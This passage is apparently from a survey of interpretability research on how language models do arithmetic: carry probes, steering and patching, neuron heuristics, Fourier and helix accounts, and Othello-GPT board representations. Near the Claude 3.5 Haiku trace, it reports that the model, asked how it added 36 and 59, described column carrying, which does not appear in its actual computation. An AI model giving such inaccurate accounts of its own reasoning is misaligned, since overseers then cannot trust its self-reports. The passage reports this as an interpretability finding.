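Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates this potential with random noise and then rounds it down. It makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number, so errors are much more likely at a potential of 1.98 than at 1.51. The model's errors fit this explanation well. At the digit they analysed most closely, 93% of errors were off by exactly one, and these off-by-one errors were common where the potential was near 1 or 2 and rare in between. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit best.

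Probes trained on the final layer at the same digit decoded the carry with 96.8% accuracy, the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6%, and the correct answer digit with 94.9%. Rounding down the output of a probe for the potential gave the right carry 92.1% of the time.

These scores may not show that the network computes the potential or the carry. The potential is a weighted sum of the digits, so a linear probe can calculate it from them, as it can a carry bit. A probe can also score well with only partial information. Wen and colleagues tested the carry on equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s. On that set, a classifier given only the sum of the next column would be right about 95.6% of the time, slightly less often than their probe.

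The pattern of errors is ambiguous too. The potential for one column equals the sum of the next column plus that column's own potential, divided by ten:

Φₖ = (rₖ₋₁ + Φₖ₋₁) / 10

With three random numbers, Φₖ₋₁ has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a model read the next column exactly and always used 1.5 for Φₖ₋₁, its error in Φₖ would have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same noise level Wen and colleagues found. For three numbers, the error curve therefore fits a one-column look-ahead about as well as it fits a noisy reading of every column.

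Sums of more numbers help separate the two explanations. For sums of four and five numbers, the one-column rule predicts noise of about 0.06, but the fitted values were 0.12 and 0.25, respectively. At least in those cases, something besides a short look-ahead must be degrading the carry.

Two further experiments were meant to show that the potential matters to the model. In one, Wen and colleagues steered the final layer along the direction from the average activation for a 4 with a carry of 1 to the average for a 5 with a carry of 2. In both groups, the column's own sum ended in 3. In the four examples they describe, two errors with a potential close to a whole number switched to the right digit after a little steering, while two correct answers needed more steering to change. This shows that the errors lie near the boundary between two digits. It doesn't show that the carry caused the change,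 because the two groups also differ in the digit the model is about to write. In any model, steering along a direction that separates 4s from 5s just before the output would probably change one into the other.

The other experiment corrects the model's answers using two probes, one that decodes the last digit of the column's sum and one that decodes the potential. In the example above, these values might be 5 and 1.51. If the potential may be off by up to 0.1 either way, the only plausible carry is 1, so the digit should be 6. If the model is about to output 7, the method replaces it with 6. If the decoded potential were 1.95, carries of 1 and 2 would both be plausible, and the method would keep the 7.

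| Method | Digits correct | Errors fixed | Correct digits left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | | |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.3% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Two probes, tolerance of 0.1 | 89.6% | 30.5% | 98.1% |
| One probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 31.7% | 97.7% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often holds the right values even when it writes the wrong digit. The improvement partly supports this, but the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have done some of the adding. The correction also overwrites the model's output from outside, so it can't show that the model uses either value. A more informative comparison replaced one probe's reading at a time with the true value. The method got 96.0% of digits right with the true carry, but only 90.5% with the true column sum. The model's final layer therefore holds the column's own sum more reliably than the carry,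 as both the noise account and the look-ahead account predict.

Wen and colleagues examined two small addition networks that Quirke and colleagues had trained. The activations of the one whose training was incomplete showed the same smooth transitions between neighbouring digits, and the same errors near whole numbers. In the fully trained one, the digits formed more isolated clusters. The continuous carry may therefore be a sign that a network hasn't fully learned addition.

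### Carries that interventions did not control

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a more demanding test on Olmo-3-7B, comparing a version trained with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions wrote out their reasoning before answering sums of two, four or six digits.

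Probes at the end of the prompt identified incoming carries with 71% accuracy in the earlier version and 74% in the final one, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value gave 57%. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes' accuracy was 57% and 61%, respectively. Probes for the answer digits did no better than guessing. The low scores may be due more to the probes than to the model, since each probe had at most 192 training examples for 4,096 activations.

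Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways, using problems chosen so that a different incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. An intervention counted as a full success only if the model gave the complete predicted answer.

- **Steering.** He moved the activations at one position along the probe's direction until they matched the average for the opposite carry. Compared with equally large moves in unrelated directions, this had practically no effect on how strongly either version preferred the predicted answer.
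- **Learned swaps.** A distributed alignment search looked for directions that held the carry. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping along them succeeded fully in 1.6% of cases in the earlier version and 12.5% in the final one. The other digits stayed the same in 62.5% and 90.3% of cases.
- **Patching.** He replaced all the activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. On 64 pairs, this never produced the complete predicted answer, and it moved the model towards the predicted digit in only 42% of cases.

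The failure of the learned swaps is the most surprising, because the search could choose among many directions and ended up swapping about half of the activation space. But the swaps had also failed on the data used to select them, with success rates of 3.1% and 9.4%. The search may never have found the carry, so the swaps' failure on new problems is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

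Dalton leaves several explanations open. The model may spread the carry over many positions and layers, or store it in a nonlinear form that these methods can't isolate. The interventions may have been in the wrong place, or the search may have been poorly optimised. The model may also have no internal variable that corresponds to a carry.

The model could also read the carry from its own written reasoning. Once it has written that the tens column gives 12 and that it carries a 1, patching a few later positions does not remove that text. Dalton tested this possibility by blocking attention to parts of the reasoning. Blocking only the statement that used a carry disrupted the final model's answers about as much as blocking a random statement. Also blocking the statement before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, was more disruptive than blocking a random pair. This is consistent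 with the model taking the carry from the text, but blocking both statements also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the carry may not explain the whole effect.

The results for Qwen and Olmo are compatible. Wen and colleagues steered the last layer of a model that writes only the answer, and counted a change of one digit as a success. Dalton worked mostly at earlier points in a model that reasons in writing, and required the rest of the answer to stay intact. He also notes that the digit interventions in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) failed to adjust the carries correctly. According to his literature review, no one has yet found a representation in a language model that can be edited to change an answer digit correctly and update the resulting carry while leaving the rest of the computation intact.

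### Running sums in multiplication

Long multiplication has an intermediate variable that a linear probe can't calculate exactly from the digits. Write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers, counting from the units. Column *k* of the answer collects the partial products, which are all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k:

- partial products: sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over i + j = k
- running sum: tₖ = sₖ + cₖ
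- answer digit: the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10
- next carry: cₖ₊₁ = tₖ / 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, the units give 2 · 4 = 8. The tens give 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 · 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

A weighted sum of separately stored digits can't equal their product, for the same reason that it can't give the answer digit in addition. But for random digits, the best weighted sum explains about 83% of the variation in the product, so a probe with an R² of 0.8 for partial products would not be evidence that a network multiplies.

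*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same two-layer design, both trained to multiply four-digit numbers and write the units digit first. The first was trained only on questions and answers and got less than 1% of its answers fully right. A twelve-layer network trained this way did no better. The second two-layer network's training examples initially included the intermediate steps, which the researchers removed a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy.

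Linear probes in the second layer decoded the running sum with much smaller errors in the successful network than in the failed one. The two networks have the same architecture and task, so the probe's ability can't easily explain this difference. In the successful network, changing one input digit also affected the answer digits it should affect, while in the failed network some of these effects were missing.

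The successful network's attention suggests how it builds the running sum. Heads in the first layer each read a pair of digits, such as a₁ and b₁, at positions before the answer digit that depends on them. Heads in the second layer then read those positions. Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products and retrieving them later. But a first-layer head outputs only a weighted mix of the vectors for its two digits, so the multiplication has to happen afterwards. The attention patterns therefore show where the network gets its digits but not where it multiplies them.

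Bai and colleagues didn't swap the running sum between problems. They changed the training instead, adding a penalty whenever a linear readout from two attention heads mispredicted the running sum:

loss = usual loss + λ · average of (predicted tₖ − true tₖ)²

With this addition, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. A network that has to hold the running sum can therefore learn the task, so the running sum is useful to a network of this size. This doesn't prove that the first successful network used it. The two networks also gathered their digits slightly differently, since one head in the new network read all the digits it needed at once.

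The running sum may be less essential than these results suggest. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty of multiplication comes from writing the problem as a single line of digits. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighbouring entries, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. A network working in that format would have different intermediate values, so a probe for the running sum could miss a procedure that works.

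*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) originally reported that language models trained on multiplication could identify some partial products but did not use them to multiply. The main text of the 2026 revision relies instead on how accurately models predict each digit of the answer. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on products of three- to five-digit numbers, got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time and the middle digits as little as 10% of the time. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9, while the middle digits depend on several products and a carry. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit, and use larger combinations only when necessary.

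The accuracy pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a network partway through learning the column method, since the middle digits need the most products under any method. Bai and colleagues' network with the extra penalty learned the digits in a similar order, starting with the two lowest and the highest and working inwards. It ended with 99% accuracy and a decodable running sum.

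## Heuristics in place of an arithmetic procedure

The failed attempts to edit a carry leave open the possibility that language models add without one. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded from a study of four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, none of which gives the answer alone.

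The prompts looked like "226 − 68 =", with any of the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. Every number and every answer was a single token, so a model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while GPT-J got 23% and 9%. The analysis of each model used only problems that model had solved.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

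The first step was to find the parts of the model that matter. The researchers ran a model on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one MLP or attention head, at one position, with its output on an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17. They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the right answer *r* towards the other problem's answer *r′*:

E = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

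Here P is a probability before the swap and P\* is the same probability after it. If a swap raises the probability of *r′* from 1% to 4% and halves the probability of *r*, E is ½ · (3 + 1) = 2.

In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads had a large effect. One copies the first number to the "=" position, another the second number, and a third the operator. Most of the computation then happens at that position, in the MLPs of the second half of the network. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

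To check that these parts suffice, the researchers kept them and replaced the outputs of all the others with their averages over many problems. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

F = (NL(kept parts) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This does not mean that 96% of problems were answered correctly, because NL is close to 1 even when the right answer scores a close second.

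The next test was a linear probe for the answer itself, with one output for each of 1,000 possible answers. It was accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The heads that deliver the two numbers are in layers 15 and 16, so the probe became accurate about when both numbers arrived. The network, rather than the probe, had probably done the arithmetic, because the training problems covered all four operations and a weighted sum can't add the numbers in one problem and subtract them in the next.

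The researchers then repeated the swaps on single neurons in the later MLPs. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. This comes to 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### Many weak rules and one answer

To see what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern. They sorted the patterns into five types:

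- a range, such as answers from 150 to 180
- a remainder, such as a first number that leaves 2 when divided by 5
- a digit pattern, such as answers ending in 64
- two equal numbers, which in subtraction favours the answer 0
- a small set of unrelated answers, which occurs only in division

Some neurons respond to the answer and directly raise the scores of the matching tokens. Others respond to just one of the two numbers and often pass information to later neurons.

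Four rules of these types are enough to pick out 158. The first rule in this table comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other three are invented. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 3 or 8 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
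| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting 68 from 226 on paper takes two borrows, one from the tens and one from the hundreds. None of the four rules involves a borrow. The two range rules depend only on the rough sizes of the two numbers, and the other two depend only on their last digits.

An automated test matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covers *k* problems, the test takes the *k* problems on which the neuron is most active (or, for neurons that directly raise the scores of answers, the *k* on which the neuron most favours the right answer). It assigns the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of these problems are ones the rule covers. The test classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

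### Switching the rules off

If the rules produce the answers, then switching off a rule should mainly damage performance on the problems it covers. The researchers set all neurons of one type to zero and tested 100 problems the rule covers and 100 it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on the others. The drop was only partial because some neurons stay inactive on problems they should respond to, and because several other rules support the same answer. In the table, removing "even" leaves 158 tied with 153, and in a real model any further rule can break the tie.

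In a second experiment, the researchers used only the numbers in each problem to identify which rules apply, then switched off the neurons that fit those rules best. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to rules that don't apply.

The labels predict which problems a neuron matters for. The experiments give weaker evidence about how the neurons work together. The researchers chose these neurons for their effect on the answer, so removing them would hurt performance whatever the mechanism.

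The heuristics also produce wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more neurons assigned to them on average, although the researchers had suspected that they would have too few heuristics. They differed from the solved problems in that their neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The researchers also looked for signs that the rules replace a different method learned earlier in training. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. The final set of neurons built up gradually from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to the last copy at step 143,000. At the intermediate stages, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for 79% of what the rules contributed. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons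 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method, but Pythia-6.9B is a poor test case because it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right even at the end of training.

### What this does to the argument from decoding

The study decoded the answer with a probe and used interventions to locate the neurons that produce it, but found no carry, borrow or sequence of column steps. It concludes that the models combine many memorised rules, an approach between running a robust algorithm and memorising answers.

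Ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that Llama3-8B adds column by column. Yan decoded carries from the instruction-tuned version of the model, but that doesn't show it either, since a linear probe can compute the carries from the digits.

However, the study was poorly suited to finding a carry. None of its five types corresponds to "the units digits add up to ten or more", so a neuron that detected this would have been given another label or left in the unclassified 9%. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by what people can recognise.

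### Sums as waves

Three other accounts describe addition in models of the same period, and none of them includes a chain of carries.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. It reached 99.7% accuracy on new sums. Between layers 20 and 30, the top token under the logit lens was rarely the right answer but often within 10 of it.

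They then looked at the scores that single layers give to each possible answer. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favours all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favours answers with the right last digit. Most MLPs also favour numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves, shows that a few waves account for most of these scores. A wave that peaks at the answer *s* and repeats every *T* numbers has the form

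cos(2π(n − s) / T)

where *n* is the candidate answer. With *T* = 2, the wave gives 1 to every even number and −1 to every odd one. Adding waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, all with equal weight, gives 4.00 to 108, 3.81 to 118 and 1.12 to 109. The short waves eliminate the neighbours of 108, and the long wave separates it from 118. (A number exactly 100 away would tie, so longer waves are needed too.)

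Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering either the long or the short waves out of the layers' outputs, with the boundary at a period of about ten. The model's accuracy was then:

| Filtered part | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error also fit this account. With long waves removed from the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. With short waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6.

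Much of this depends on how a model represents numbers before it learns to add. GPT-2-small reached 54% accuracy on the task when trained from random weights. It reached 100% in all five attempts when it started with a trained model's number vectors and random weights everywhere else. Those vectors already contain waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Evidence about larger models is weaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals aren't public, made errors that were always multiples of ten. These errors could come from combining a correct last digit with a wrong estimate of the size, but they could also come from dropping a carry in column addition.

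### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the number vectors. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that the vector for a number *a* is close to a fixed matrix times this list:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a hand on a dial with *T* marks. The first entry grows steadily with the number, which stretches the circles into a helix.

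A network can add numbers on dials by adding their angles. On the dial with ten marks, the marks are 36° apart. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or mark 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with a hundred marks, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is mark 95. No carry passes between the dials. The ten-mark dial is easier to read exactly than the hundred-mark dial, whose marks are only 3.6° apart.

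Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, and propose that GPT-J carries it out in four stages:

1. It places *a* and *b* on helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for the answer.

The evidence for the first stage is good. Patching the clean activations for *a* into a run with a different first number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in just the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, more than an equally large general-purpose summary of the activations did (6.13). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit doesn't explain the result.

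The later stages are less certain. The helix for a + b is the answer in another form, so finding it late in the network, and finding that it controls the output, would be expected under any method. The distinctive step is the rotation, which would need something like

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this. They add that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together, and that the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

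### A rough total and a last digit

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs, then mapped how its units affect one another on this one problem.

The trace splits into two paths. In one, which works with approximate sizes, units for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a unit for a sum near 92. The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. A unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to units for a sum that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

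Combining a rough total with the exact last digit gives the right answer whenever the rough total is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. For 347 + 253, a rough total of 597 and a last digit of 0 give 600. This method has no separate carry, so a researcher would find no carry bit to switch from 1 to 0.

Interventions on the real model mostly agreed with the trace. Suppressing the units for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which keeps the original tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2. The substitute reproduces the MLPs with an error of about a fifth. When a user asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, a method that does not appear in the trace.

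The network needs units for pairs of last digits because a single unit can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. A linear probe can't compute the answer digit from separately stored digits for the same reason. One layer has to recognise particular pairs and a later layer has to combine them, so the network computes in a short sequence of steps, with one depending on another.

### Are these rival accounts?

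To a large extent, the four accounts describe the same thing in different terms. A rule about remainders is a sum of waves. Take the rule "the answer ends in 3 or 8", which is the same as leaving a remainder of 3 after division by 5. It can be written exactly as

1/5 + 2/5 · cos(2π(n − 3)/5) + 2/5 · cos(4π(n − 3)/5)

which is 1 for 153 and 158 and 0 for every number in between. The two waves have periods 5 and 2.5, two of the periods that Zhou and colleagues found. A range such as 150 to 180 is made up mostly of long waves. The rough total and the last digit in Claude correspond to the long and short waves.

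Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the sums, and modelled each neuron's input as a mix of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about three quarters of the performance. A neuron whose input is a wave in *a* + *b* with period 10 is active for sums with certain last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder or pattern heuristic.

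One disagreement between the accounts is whether waves explain the whole mechanism. Llama3-8B has a subtraction neuron that responds to answers divisible by 8, which doesn't fit periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to two equal numbers doesn't follow a wave in the answer at all. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. This evidence supports the view of Nikankin and colleagues that the waves are one part of a larger mechanism.

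The other question is whether the network uses a single operation, rotation, for all pairs of numbers or has memorised the pairs of digits one by one. Claude's units for particular pairs look more like a memorised table. Behaviour alone can hardly settle this, because there are only a hundred pairs of digits and all of them appear in a language model's training data.

### Parallel procedures also look like rules

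Finding many local rules may not be evidence against a procedure. For example, the probe with three hidden neurons computes the answer digit from the sum of two digits. Sorting its neurons by type would give two ranges and a size estimate, but it would miss the carry, which is the difference between two of the neurons.

Llama3-8B also has little room for a long sequence of steps, because both numbers reach the "=" position only about halfway through its layers. A procedure that fits in the remaining layers would have to do most of its work in parallel, as Quirke, Neo and Barez's small networks do when they label every column before resolving the carries.

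Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the heuristics are parts of a more organised method that treats units, tens and hundreds separately. They searched for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one column, then swapped those neurons' activations between problems. For example, swapping the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swaps produced the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Failed swaps rarely shifted probability to answers in which a different column had changed.

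They also looked at 20 neurons per group in each layer and found the familiar rules in the expected groups. For example, a neuron for even answers was in the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. This check was small and qualitative. The groups are also much larger than the bag of heuristics, since together they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied.

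None of these problems involved carries, so the researchers tested carries separately. The base was again 347 + 231 = 578, but the donor was 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. Swapping the units group mostly favoured 572, whereas a carry would give 582. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate parts of the network probably handle carries. The result is also hard to explain by a method that uses only a rough total and a last digit, since 582 is the number ending in 2 closest to 578. Llama 3 8B seems to preserve the tens digit more reliably than that method would.

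Sorting neurons or switching them off can't distinguish a parallel procedure from a bag of rules, because the procedure and the rules would lose accuracy in the same way. The difference is whether some rules depend on the results of others. A researcher could test for this by changing the output of one group, such as the neurons for the units digits, and checking whether the later neurons for the tens respond as they would in a procedure. The neurons that respond to a single number and feed later ones suggest at least some dependence of this kind. The carry test showed no sign of a longer chain, from units to tens, in the neurons that were changed.

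### Other formats and longer numbers

Later work has extended the bag-of-heuristics account to other kinds of prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, and the overlap between the three lists was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The shared neurons mostly implemented the same types of rule in all three formats.

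They also took calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, which shows that the same neurons help produce the answer in every format. But the repair is unsurprising, because the copied activations come from late in the network, in a run on the same numbers, and already favour the right answer.

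Models that read and write one digit at a time seem to organise the work differently. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B as it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer. The group of neurons for the hundreds took up 70% to 90% of the later layers. A smaller group for the tens appeared mainly in layers 28 to 31, and there was none for the units. The researchers suggest that the tens group determines whether a carry affects the digit being written.

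All the experiments in this section use numbers of at most three digits. With longer numbers, carrying matters again even in models that read three digits at once. Llama 3 would split 123,456 + 789,654 into groups of three digits and write the first group of the answer, 913, before the second, 110. The first groups add up to 912, so to write 913 the model has to determine that 456 + 654 exceeds 999. Rules about sizes and last digits within a group can't determine that, so the model needs either a carry between the groups or a rough estimate of the second groups' sum.

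## Board states in networks trained on game moves

Researchers found that a network trained on Othello moves represents the state of the board, although its training data contained no boards. They can edit this intermediate variable almost freely. They have not yet found an arithmetic carry in a language model that they can edit cleanly.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

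Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. The list contains only the squares where players placed discs, so it leaves out the discs' colours, the four starting discs and every change of colour.

Suppose black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black, and white replies C4, which turns D4 white. Black can now play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. The move list, "C5, C4", doesn't mention D4, but D3 is legal only because D4 has turned white. The natural intermediate variable is therefore the board state, meaning which disc, if any, is on each square.

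Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal top choices 5.17% of the time. To test whether the network was just memorising games, they also trained one on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

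### Editing one disc

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, mislabeling at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer mislabeled only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. On the untrained network, these more flexible probes did barely better than the linear ones, so their flexibility can't explain the result. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

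They then tested whether the network uses this board. They chose one disc, changed its colour in the probe's reading and adjusted the activations *x* until the probe gave the new board:

x′ = x − α · ∂loss/∂x, repeated for several steps

The loss is low when the probe's output matches the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. A single edit did not last, because the next layer could restore the old colour using information from earlier positions. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after the fourth layer and every later one.

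In the example, changing D4 back to black should make D3 illegal and make B4 and F4 legal. The changed board can't occur after two moves of a real game, because white's move always flips at least one black disc. The network therefore can't have memorised which moves follow it.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards a real game could reach and 1,000 that led to impossible boards. For each edit, they counted the illegal squares among the network's top choices and the legal squares missing from them. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, while the unedited network's predictions, scored against the same new boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59. This is comparable to editing a network so that it answers 590 instead of 600. The edits were fitted to the probe's reading, not to the moves, so fitting to the expected answers can't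 explain the low error.

### Mine and yours

The conclusion that the board is nonlinear lasted less than a year. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly:

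| Probe and labels | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| One hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Linear, untrained network | 37% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move or "yours" when white is to move. Colour is therefore the exclusive or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive or from two features that the network stores separately. Slightly more than half of all squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%, roughly what the linear colour probes achieved.

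"Mine" and "yours" are also more useful labels for the task than "black" and "white", because the rules are the same for both players. Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely represents the board. A failed probe may mean that the researcher's labels don't match how the network encodes the variable.

The untrained baseline in this table is too low to be informative. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, so a probe that scores 35% isn't extracting all it could. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) provides a better comparison for the researchers' own copy of the network. They measured the share of errors a probe removes compared with always guessing each square's most common label. A linear probe on the raw list of moves removed 79%, and one on the trained network's activations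 removed 97.5%. A linear probe can therefore recover much of the board from the moves alone, but it recovers a good deal more from the network's activations.

The linear probes also made editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Across 1,000 such edits, this reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

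Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the probes had missed a second copy of the board. After the sixth layer, they removed the probe's two directions for each square and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the chance level for three labels. The network therefore seems to hold only one linear copy of the board at that layer.

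However, the network can also find legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got the whole board right with the first at which the network's top choices were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first. Late in the game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so simple rules may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

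### Sixty moves in eight layers

These results are good evidence that Othello-GPT works in at least two stages, first computing the board from the moves and then computing the legal moves from the board. The edits don't show whether it computes the board by a compact rule, because they overwrite a board that the network has already computed.

A short program could compute the board by replaying the game, adding a disc for each move and turning the trapped ones. Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this, because each update needs the finished board from the previous one. Each layer can read from previous positions only what earlier layers computed there. If the board after move 29 is complete after the third layer, move 30 can use it in the fourth layer at the earliest. Every update therefore takes at least one layer, and Othello-GPT's eight layers allow at most eight updates in a row. Nanda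 and colleagues note that replaying a full game would take 60 updates.

The networks that tracked reshuffled objects avoided a similar limit by combining several reshuffles before applying them. Combining moves would be much harder in Othello because a move's effect depends on the board. Playing C4 flips different discs in different games, so combining two moves would require describing what they do to every possible board.

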